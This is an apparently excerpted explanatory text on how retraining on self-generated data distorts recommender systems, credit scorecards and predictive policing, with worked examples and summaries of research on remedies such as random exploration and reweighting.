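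Retraining creates this gap and then preserves it. Both predictions are accurate at the stable point, so comparing predicted and actual watch times would reveal no error. The ranking can also be wrong, because a better Welsh video, with a signal of 1.5, settles at 1.88 and stays behind the English video with a signal of 1. Hardt's result about ranking requires the feedback to be equally strong for all videos.

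The gap is easier to correct than to notice. The English video's prediction rose by 1 and then by 0.5, while the Welsh video's rose by 1 and then by 0.2. The platform can use these changes to estimate a separate b for each group and find that the two videos have the same signal. It would then have to decide whether to rank by the signal or by the watch time that its own promotion helps create.

### Videos that nobody sees

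Hardt's proof also relies on common support, meaning that every kind of video must keep appearing under each new model, though how often it appears may change drastically. If one kind makes up half of all views under one model and a thousandth under the next, a refit that treats each kind separately still recovers that kind's average watch time.

There is no average if the share falls to zero. In the table, the first refit raises the prediction from 0 to 1 because some people watched the video despite the prediction of 0. If the platform showed only videos with high predictions, nobody would watch this one, and the refit would have no watch time to learn from. The model might guess from similar videos, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the guess will improve. A lender that retrains only on approved loans has the same problem.

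The theorem also assumes unlimited data. A video with ten views a month keeps its support, but its average watch time will be mostly noise. Platforms can explore by reserving some recommendation slots for videos with low or uncertain predictions.

### Simulations of narrowing choices

Before there was a general theory, researchers simulated recommendation loops to see whether they narrowed what people consume. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each round added ten new items, and every user chose one item, based partly on taste and partly on its position in the recommended list.

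To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. They compared these scores with the scores under ideal recommendations, which matched each user's true tastes. When they trained the recommender once, users became slightly too similar and then recovered. When they retrained it every round, every method except random recommendation made users more similar than their tastes justified. The excess kept growing and did not make users any better off. Users who benefited less from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbors'.

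Tastes never changed in this simulation, so the narrowing came from the recommendations and from training on the resulting choices as if they reflected only taste. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining, because the recommender that Chaney and colleagues trained once learned from 50 rounds of choices made without it, while the one they retrained had only ten such rounds. They also tried weighting the recorded choices differently to offset the influence of past recommendations. In preliminary tests with repeated training, this reduced the excess similarity and made users better off.

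In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens if recommendations change users' tastes. In their model, a user's interest in an item generally rises after a click and falls if the user sees the item but ignores it. Higher interest also makes a click more likely, from 50% at an interest of 0 to 73% at an interest of 1, so an item that starts well tends to do even better. They simulated 5,000 steps, recommending five items at a time. Under every recommendation method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items.

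In the simulation, more accurate recommenders caused faster narrowing. The fastest always chose the items whose appeal would grow most quickly, and methods that had to learn by trial and error were slower. Even random recommendations eventually drove interests to extremes. Jiang and colleagues had already proved that this would happen in their model if the same items kept appearing. They found that regularly adding new items could prevent it, because the system could then limit how often anyone saw the same one. The simulation shows how the choice of recommender affects the speed, but it can't show whether real people's interests work this way.

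Later simulations start from real records. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchases and reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied while concentrating overall demand on a few popular items. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, added music listening from Last.fm and revised part of that conclusion. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often still made more varied choices than those who followed them less. But at any fixed rate of following, each user's choices became less varied over time with every recommender tested. The effect on overall demand depended on the recommender and the market.

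It is unclear how much of this decline recommendations caused. How often simulated users followed them mainly affected how varied choices were at the start, and had less effect on the trend. When the users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or ones they had bought or played before, and those habits could narrow choices even without a recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite conflicting experiments on real platforms. Recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to in some and broadened individual choices in others.

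### When badly served users leave

A recommender can also lose the users it serves badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a group's size in the next round as its current size times the fraction of users who stay, plus new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the model's error on the group rises.

One simulation began with two groups of 1,000 users each, and another 1,000 joined each group every round. The first model served both groups well. By chance, one group then lost slightly more users, and the next model fitted the other group slightly better. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the group that had lost more users. If users leave at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group, a group with a 2% error rate and 1,000 arrivals per round would grow to 50,000, because 2% of 50,000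 is 1,000. A group with a 50% error rate would stop growing at 2,000 and would then provide about 4% of the data.

Neither group started at a disadvantage. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about Pagan and colleagues' simulated platform, where the loop created the imbalance.

Hashimoto and colleagues also showed that a model can be a fixed point of retraining even if retraining doesn't bring it back after a small disturbance. Suppose the right prediction is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, but the model has to give everybody the same number. If the groups are equal in size, squared error is lowest at 0, and refitting leaves the model there. Suppose also that each user's chance of staying is e^(−loss). If one group's share of users becomes one percentage point larger than the other's, the model moves toward that group, more of that group stays, and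 its lead grows by about a tenth in the next round. Over further rounds, the model drifts toward serving that group alone.

Their remedy is to minimize the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, rather than the average loss. This gives extra weight to the users the model currently serves badly. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower bound on the smallest group's share of users. If the limit is set from that bound, no group's loss can exceed the loss under the worst reweighting, so reducing that loss protects every group. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, this method made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did.

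Whether a fairness rule keeps users depends on why they leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), which examines how fairness rules affect the mix of users over time, distinguishes services that people leave because of errors, such as voice recognition, from those they leave after a rejection, such as loans. Equalizing approval rates could keep both groups of loan applicants, but it would do little for speakers whose words the system keeps getting wrong. Reweighting can increase the influence of the few users who remain in a group, but once they have all left, there is no data from them to reweight.

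## Consumer lending: repayment is seen only for approved loans

Lenders estimate applicants' chances of repayment with a model called a scorecard. They see repayment only on the loans they approve, so a scorecard that is too harsh on a group is much harder to correct than one that is too generous.

Suppose a lender earns $300 when a borrower repays and loses $700 when one defaults. It breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay, so it sets the cut-off for approval at a 70% predicted chance of repayment. Its scorecard is wrong by 20 points about two groups, each with 1,000 applicants a year. The overrated group repays 60% of the time, but the scorecard predicts 80%. The lender approves these applicants and loses an average of $100 on each. When it next refits the scorecard, the estimate falls to 60%, and the losses stop because the lender now rejects the group.

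The underrated group would repay 80% of the time, but the scorecard estimates 60%. The lender refuses everyone in the group and forgoes an average of $100 on each applicant, or $100,000 a year. This loss doesn't appear in its accounts. Because the lender gets no repayment data from the group, the estimate isn't corrected and the loss recurs every year.

Bad luck alone can make a lender permanently stop lending to a group that meets its standard. Suppose the lender requires a 70% repayment rate and judges a group that repays 75% of the time by its first 20 borrowers. There is about a one in five chance that 13 or fewer of them repay, which puts the estimate below 70% and ends lending to the group. A group that repays only 65% of the time may have a lucky start, but then the lender keeps lending to it and eventually learns that its rate is too low.

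The asymmetry is weaker if the lender has other evidence. It might judge a group partly by similar applicants, or use a credit bureau's records of how refused applicants handled their other debts.

### What the approved loans can reveal

The selective-labels problem has a short mathematical statement. Let x be an applicant's features, let y be 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and let π(x) be the chance that the lender approves someone with features x. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write the distribution of the labeled data as

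P_π(x, y) ∝ P(y | x) π(x) P(x)

Each kind of applicant appears in the data on approved loans in proportion to how common it is, P(x), multiplied by its chance of approval, π(x). If π(x) is 0.1, that kind is underrepresented, but the repayment rate among its borrowers still reflects P(y | x). If π(x) is zero, it has no borrowers, so the rate can't be estimated from them. Under a fixed cut-off, π(x) is either zero or one for every kind of applicant.

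The formula assumes that approval depends only on x. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment against them, even when the scorecard favors them. If the file doesn't record court judgments, approved borrowers will repay more often than refused applicants with the same x would have, so the scorecard will overestimate how often the refused applicants would have repaid. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes this as a missing variable that affects both approval and repayment. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) notes that lenders cannot use data to test directly whether such a variable exists, though they can partly test whether every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

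Without assumptions about refused applicants, we can learn very little from the records about applicants as a whole. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company made 53,367 of these loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers (16%) defaulted. The default rate across all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted.

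### Why a fixed cut-off can block learning

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that sees each applicant's FICO score, a common American credit score, but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. The bank needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. It begins by lending to everyone above some starting score, fits a model to the repayments, and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. The bank's decisions became nearly the best possible when the starting score was lenient, but were essentially useless when it was 650 or more, however much data the bank collected.

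They also proved that a lender can get stuck permanently if its learning method never approves a kind of applicant the lender previously refused. Some common methods behave this way when the current decision rule makes no errors on the training data, because they change the rule only in response to errors. If a lender using such a method starts out too strict and its approved borrowers all repay as predicted, it keeps its rule and never reaches the best one.

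The theorem does not cover lenders that fit a smooth curve to their approved borrowers' repayment rates and extend it below the cut-off. Such a lender may then approve people it used to refuse. Whether that helps depends on the curve's shape below the cut-off, where there are no data. The simulated bank used a smooth curve and still failed when its starting scores were strict.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below the cut-off and the lender approves 5% of them by lottery. If 40 of these 50 borrowers repay, the lender can count each of the 50 as 20 applicants and estimate that 800 of the 1,000 would have repaid. Each borrower gets a weight of 1/π(x), where π(x) is the probability of approving an applicant with features x. The lender could also approve every twentieth application instead of holding a lottery,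 and it can still approve everyone above the cut-off.

In one simulation, repayment did not rise steadily with the score, so profitable applicants fell into two separate score ranges. Lenders with fixed cut-offs settled on a rule that ignored the lower range. Lenders that explored eventually found the best single cut-off.

### Retraining toward the wrong answer

A lender that retrains indefinitely with unlimited data can still end up with a model as far from the right one as its formula allows. Valdrighi and colleagues proved this with the earlier example of two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender refuses the more common kind, 90% of applicants, whenever the model's one adjustable number, θ, is above zero.

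If the lender could see every label, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of this loss is σ(θ) − 0.1, where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every allowed θ, the loss rises with θ, and the best choice is zero. But the lender sees only the rare kind, for whom the loss is log(1 + e^−θ). This loss falls as θ rises, so the best choice appears to be the maximum, at the opposite end of the allowed range.

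At θ = 0, retraining does not change the model. But at θ = 0.01, the estimate for the common kind is 49.75%, just below the 50% cut-off, and the next refit moves θ to its maximum. The convergence theorems for retraining do not rule this out, because they assume that the lender sees every label.

### Training against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy requires a lowest and a highest plausible repayment rate, l and u, for each kind of refused applicant. The lender then fits the model to the actual labels of approved applicants and to the worst case within that range for refused applicants.

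The worst case is easy to find because the expected loss changes in a straight line with the repayment rate, so it is always at one end of the range. If ℓ₀ is the loss when the applicant would default, and Δ is how much larger the loss is when the applicant would repay, the worst case is ℓ₀ plus the larger of lΔ and uΔ. Valdrighi and colleagues use a smoothed and slightly higher version,

ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

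which keeps the curvature that makes the best-fitting model unique.

The limits matter a lot in the two-type example. If the maximum θ is 3 and the lender knows nothing about the common kind, then l = 0 and u = 1, and the formula gives θ = 0.105 instead of 3. The common kind's estimate is 47% instead of 5%, and the average loss on all applicants is 0.74 instead of 2.75. But 47% is still below the cut-off, so the lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants, and further retraining doesn't change this. If the lender knew that the two kinds' repayment rates differed by at most 20 points, the limits would be 80% and 100%. The refit would then return θ to zero, and the lender would approve everyone.

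The limits come from an assumption that similar applicants repay at similar rates. Valdrighi and colleagues use Lₓ for the maximum change in the repayment rate per unit of difference between applicants. If people with a score of 660 repay 80% of the time, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point for every five points of score, then people with a score of 610 repay between 70% and 90% of the time.

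They proved that the method stays near the stable point that retraining with every label would reach. If full-label retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most η each round, the worst-case method ends up within κ/(1 − η) of it, where κ is the largest gap between the two methods in a single round. With η = 0.5, that distance is 2κ. The bound on κ grows with the share of applicants refused and the width of the ranges. The proof doesn't show that the model ever stops changing.

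### A simulated lender over 400 rounds

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. They based credit scores and repayment rates on FICO data for Black and white Americans. The lender approved anyone whose estimated chance of repaying was at least 50%, and its model's training included a penalty for rating the two groups differently. After each round, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. The change was larger for applicants the model rated highly.

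| How the lender trained | Result |
|---|---|
| On every applicant's label | The benchmark |
| On approved applicants' labels and the worst case for the rest | Loss close to the benchmark's, and the model nearest to the benchmark's |
| On approved applicants from the latest round | Among the worst results |
| On approved applicants from the last three rounds | Almost the same as using the latest round |
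| On approved applicants' labels and the model's own guesses for the rest, refined repeatedly | Farther from the benchmark's model, though loss matched the benchmark's in versions where scores responded more strongly |
| With a doubly robust estimator | Diverged, with very high loss and a large gap between groups |

A doubly robust estimator combines a repayment model with weights of 1/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that an applicant with characteristics x is approved. It normally works if either the model or the weights are right. Here π(x) was zero for every refused applicant, so no correct weights existed, and the researchers used the model's estimated chance of repayment instead of π(x). The failure is good evidence against using the method with a fixed cut-off, but little evidence about how it would perform for lenders that approve some applicants at random.

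By the end, the ranges for refused applicants averaged about 8 percentage points wide, from roughly 16% to 24%. Valdrighi and colleagues gave the lender an advantage, though, by supplying the correct value of Lₓ. Setting Lₓ 50% too high or too low left the loss unchanged at 0.336. The low value brought the lender's model closer to the benchmark's because it narrowed the ranges, but the narrower ranges might exclude the true repayment rate, so the guarantee no longer holds.

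A real lender would have to get a cautious upper limit for Lₓ from an expert or estimate one from applicants approved at random, because two repayment curves can match for every approved applicant and still differ completely for the refused ones. With 2,000 random approvals, the estimate averaged 0.287, against a true value of 0.15. Using it raised the loss by only 0.001, though the resulting model was farther from the benchmark's model. The population tested had a fairly smooth repayment curve, and real refused applicants might differ from the approved applicants nearest to them in ways that the features do not capture.

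### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have their own older remedy. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes reject inference, the use of refused applicants in fitting a scorecard, as typically the last stage of building one. It usually means guessing whether they would have repaid. The practice has long had critics, and in 1993 David Hand and William Henley published a paper titled *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*

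The crudest method labels every refused applicant a defaulter. Another, hard cut-off augmentation, gives that label to anyone who scores below a threshold on the existing scorecard. If the threshold is 70%, all 1,000 applicants in the underrated group become defaulters in the training data, although 800 would have repaid. The refitted estimate then falls even further below the true repayment rate of 80%.

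Parceling divides refused applicants into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, usually somewhat higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores. This works if the lender chooses the right rates, but there are no repayment data for refused applicants to check them against. Reweighting gives more influence to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, so it cannot help when no approved applicants resemble them. Heckman models estimate approval and repayment together to allow for unrecorded reasons behind an approval.

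Testing these methods requires outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it approved normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that between 73% and 84% of those it would have refused would have fallen that far behind. Most of the refusals were therefore right, but there could still be groups among the refused applicants who would have repaid.

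The table compares scorecards on the random sample. The ranking score is the chance that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepts only the best-rated 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Ranking score | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
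| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model (best version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most methods perform about as well as ignoring refused applicants, and several do worse. The most successful, bias-aware self-learning, was devised by Kozodoi and colleagues and labels only a small, carefully filtered set of refused applicants. They found that labeling all refused applicants added so many errors that the scorecard got worse. In their simulations, their method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to missing labels. A Heckman model did better only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

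The missing labels harmed testing more than training. In one simulation, a test on approved applicants predicted that 1.4% of the loans a scorecard selected would go bad, but 21% did. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced such errors by repeatedly drawing random labels for refused applicants from the current scorecard's estimates and averaging the results. In Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The estimates for refused applicants were biased, but the test was still more accurate with those applicants than without them.

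A lender without a random sample can easily mistake a model's agreement with past refusals for evidence that the refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, applied a scorecard fitted to approved applicants to 264 refused ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the study concluded that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. The result shows that the refused firms had features associated with default among approved firms, but it cannot show how many would have defaulted, because none of the 264 had a loan to repay.

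*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted after being accepted. Its author helped publish a correction for the missing labels in 2013. The new paper reproduces that work but finds that the data cannot determine the quantity the method was meant to correct.

Retraining can hide the problem further. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy fell slightly when models repeatedly learned from approved loans. In later work, they found that reject inference could raise accuracy over a retraining cycle while recall collapsed. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that a model correctly identifies. If 90 of 100 applicants would default, a model that refuses everyone is 90% accurate but identifies none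 of the ten who would repay.

### Fairness among people who got loans

A lender that checks its fairness using only approved loans can miss unfair refusals. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Suppose each of two groups has 100 such people, and the lender approves 90 in one group and 50 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the lender learns who repays only among the people it approved, so it would calculate a 100% approval rate for known repayers in both groups.

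Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that this measure is always zero when the lender uses only approved loans. Filling in the missing labels with predictions helps, but it can introduce another distortion. Suppose the lender wants to compare the share of each group that can repay, and its predictions for refused applicants are 10 points too low in both groups. If it refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other, its overall estimates are too low by 2 points for the first group and 6 for the second. The measured gap is off by 4 points, even though the predictions were equally wrong for both groups.

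Their algorithm therefore penalizes the lender both for a measured gap and for refusing people unlike those it has approved before. They tested it on simulated borrowers whose credit scores rose by one point after a repayment and fell by one after a default. Four standard algorithms left equality-of-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points. Three of the four were designed to limit such gaps or obey similar constraints. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 points for an existing fairness algorithm that had access to every label.

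The improvement cost the lender much of its profit, because the lender accepted riskier applicants, partly to learn about them. It started with 1,000 units of money and had about 1,250 under the new algorithm, compared with about 1,630 under the standard ones.

### Lenders that approved applicants at random

Some lenders have run experiments of this kind, mostly to find out how loans affect borrowers. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that made three-month loans to small businesses at an annualized interest rate of 60%. A scoring model separated clearly good and clearly bad applicants from marginal ones, and the marginal applicants got loans with a probability set in advance. The lender can then see how marginal applicants repay, but a group that the model wrongly rated as clearly bad would still get no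 loans.

Innovations for Poverty Action reports that a smartphone-app lender in Nigeria randomly split new applicants into two halves between August 2019 and February 2020. It approved everyone in one half and applied its usual credit-score cut-off to the other, so every applicant had at least a 50% chance of approval. First loans in the half with the usual cut-off were capped at about $3 to $36, so a default cost the company little. The same experiment would be more expensive for a mortgage lender because its loans are much larger.

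The 1,967 random approvals in Monedo's experiment produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. If each loan was for $375 and the lender lost half of it on default, the figures Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit calculations, the extra bad loans cost about $100,000.

A lender may not need to approve nearly so many refused applicants. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested two machine learning methods on three real datasets and found that approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to reveal how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that a lender judging by accuracy alone would decide against approving any, even though doing so improved the quality of its refusals.

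In the opening example, approving 5% of the underrated group would mean 50 loans a year. About 40 borrowers would repay, and the lender could start approving the whole group, gaining $100,000 a year. The same test on a correctly refused group that repays 60% of the time would lose about $5,000. One year's gain from an underrated group would therefore cover the losses from testing 20 correctly refused groups. At a lender like Monedo, whose refused applicants seldom repay, each test would cost several times as much, and more of the people approved would be left with debts they could not pay.

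## Predictive policing: recorded crime follows patrols

A lender knows which applicants it refused, so it knows whose repayment records are missing. Police can't tell from crime records which offenses are missing. If officers never visit a street, they record no drug offenses there, and the street looks the same in the data as one where nobody uses drugs.

Place-based predictive policing estimates where crime will happen next, so that a department can send patrols there. The best-known program, PredPol, divided a city into boxes about 500 feet across and gave officers a daily map of the boxes with the highest predicted crime. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and its formula came from a model of earthquake aftershocks:

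λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted crime rate in box n at time t, μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum covers all crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase decays at rate ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today adds 0.02 expected crimes per day at first and about half that a week later.

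Crimes get into the record in two main ways. Victims report crimes such as burglary and car theft, whether or not an officer is nearby. Officers discover other offenses, such as drug possession, mostly by being in the area, so the record of those offenses depends directly on where the forecast sent the patrol.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that didn't rely on police data. They combined a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard,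 two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The simulated patrols did not change the data, so this test had no feedback. In a second test, they added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police and used the extra crimes in making later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places then grew.

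The 20% was an assumption, so the second test shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but not how many extra crimes real officers would find. The study also did not use predictions from any deployed system, as the American news organization The Markup pointed out in 2021. The estimate assumes that drug crime happens where users live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. A national survey could still miss a local street drug market, but only an enormous error could explain a 200-fold gap.

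### Two districts and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory that involves drawing colored balls from a container. One officer covers two districts, North and South. Each ball stands for a discovered crime, and its color marks the district. Every morning, somebody draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. The ball goes back in the urn, along with a new ball of the same color for each crime the officer discovers.

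Suppose a patrol discovers six crimes in North or five in South. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, so North should get 6/11 of them, or 54.5%. But if North's current share of the balls is p, its share of new discoveries is on average

6p ÷ [6p + 5(1 − p)]

This is larger than p whenever both districts have some balls. At a share of 50%, North provides 54.5% of new discoveries. Once its share reaches 54.5%, it provides 59%, and at 90% it provides 91.5%. North's share therefore passes the right figure and keeps rising. North gets more patrols because it has more balls, and each patrol there adds more balls because North has slightly more crime.

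Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with more crime eventually receives nearly every patrol, even if the crime rates are as close as 11% and 10%. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. With one patrol a day, ten earlier discoveries in each district, and new discoveries at exactly the expected rate, North's share of patrols would reach 75% after about four and a half years but 90% only after more than 2,700 years, because old records outweigh new ones.

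Discarding old records makes the runaway much faster. If each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every day, North's share reaches 90% in about two and a half years. Real systems also discard old data. In one test, Ensign and colleagues retrained PredPol's algorithm each day on only the previous 180 days of data.

If the districts have equal crime, chance determines North's eventual share of patrols. When each patrol finds at most one crime and the urn starts with one ball of each color, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

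The researchers also tried the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day. They compared the area with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 past incidents, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. By the survey-based estimates, the first area should have received 61% of patrols, but it ended up with nearly all of them. The patrol shares from PredPol's own algorithm varied wildly from one simulated year to another and did not settle at the right figure.

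### Discounting by the chance of a visit

The remedy is to give each discovered crime less weight the more likely a patrol was to visit the area. Suppose North currently gets 80 of every 100 patrols and South gets the other 20. Officers discover 480 crimes in North and 100 in South, so North appears to have 83% of the crime. Dividing each count by the chance of a visit gives 480/0.8 = 600 for North and 100/0.2 = 500 for South, which restores the ratio of six to five.

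Ensign and colleagues used an equivalent method that discards some records at random. The department keeps the record of each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, so it keeps 20% of North's 480 and 80% of South's 100, leaving 96 and 80 records. A department can do this without access to the software's code, because the method changes only the input data. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled at the right shares, and PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around them.

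A lender can use the same weights after approving some applicants by lottery. The weights can't help if a place has no chance of a visit. Ensign and colleagues chose each day's patrol by lottery, but a map that always shows the 20 highest-rated boxes gives most boxes no chance, so a department using such a map would have to send some patrols at random. The correction also assumes that discoveries per patrol measure crime. If officers find six crimes in North only because they search more people there, the corrected data will still show more crime in North.

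Reports from residents limit the runaway feedback. Suppose people in both districts also report crimes every day, in the same ratio of six to five, whether or not an officer visits. The table shows the share of patrols that Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives North, where the correct share is 54.5%.

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on officers' discoveries | North's eventual share of patrols |
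|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 0% | 54.5% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports remove the error only if the department ignores discoveries or corrects for them. But in this example, giving reports half the weight reduces the error to about two points.

### The companies' replies

PredPol said it did not use arrests, drug offenses or traffic citations. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they forecast property and violent crime from victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe both replies in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. The last row of the table suggests the replies have some merit, because a model without discovered crime has no runaway of this kind.

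Lum answered that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents without an arrest, and so were much like PredPol's. She added that any police data will be uneven, because of differences in police attention or in residents' willingness to report. That is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it does not establish that they get worse with each retraining, which would happen only if patrols made the data more uneven.

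Supporters of these systems also argue that patrols prevent crime, which could reverse the loop. If patrols cut burglaries in one box from ten a month to six, while a box without patrols has eight, a refitted model may move the patrols to the second box. Burglaries in the first would then return to ten. The evidence on prevention is mixed. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell, while one in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-lasting ones. The Pittsburgh officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, far too few to create a feedback loop in a model trained on arrests.

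### The Los Angeles experiment

The most direct evidence on arrests comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Chance determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

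In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest Division, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The boxes had roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but also about twice as many reported crimes. Compared with analyst days, arrests per crime on algorithm days were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders conducted this research.

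The design could detect an immediate change in who was arrested when an algorithm replaced an analyst. It was fairly precise for whole divisions, which had thousands of arrests, but not for the boxes. In Southwest's boxes, Black people made up 70% of arrests on analyst days (71 of 102) and 76% on algorithm days (158 of 208). Chance could easily produce that difference, but the data are also consistent with a true increase of up to about 17 points.

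If the analysts were already sending patrols to over-policed places, comparing them with an algorithm that did the same would show no difference. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the results cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they don't cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The experiment was also unsuited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so crimes recorded on either kind of day joined the history available on both. If the record had become more distorted over the months, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day, and comparing them would have hidden much of it. To measure a loop, a department would need to keep some areas off the system for months and compare them with the rest.

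### When victims do not report

Reported crime also has a selection problem. Americans report 63% of robberies to the police but only 38% of simple assaults, according to a national survey. Akpinar and colleagues studied the effect of differences in reporting rates in a simulation of Bogotá. In a survey of about 10,000 people there, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts.

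They generated six years of artificial crimes, removed the unreported ones, and fitted a model similar to PredPol's. Each day, the model picked the 50 kilometer-wide grid squares with the most predicted crime. In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest reporting rate, it picked only 20% as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked 126% as many as it should have. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy to become a predicted hot spot.

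Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares within a district. The errors did not consistently favor richer or poorer areas, and Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts.

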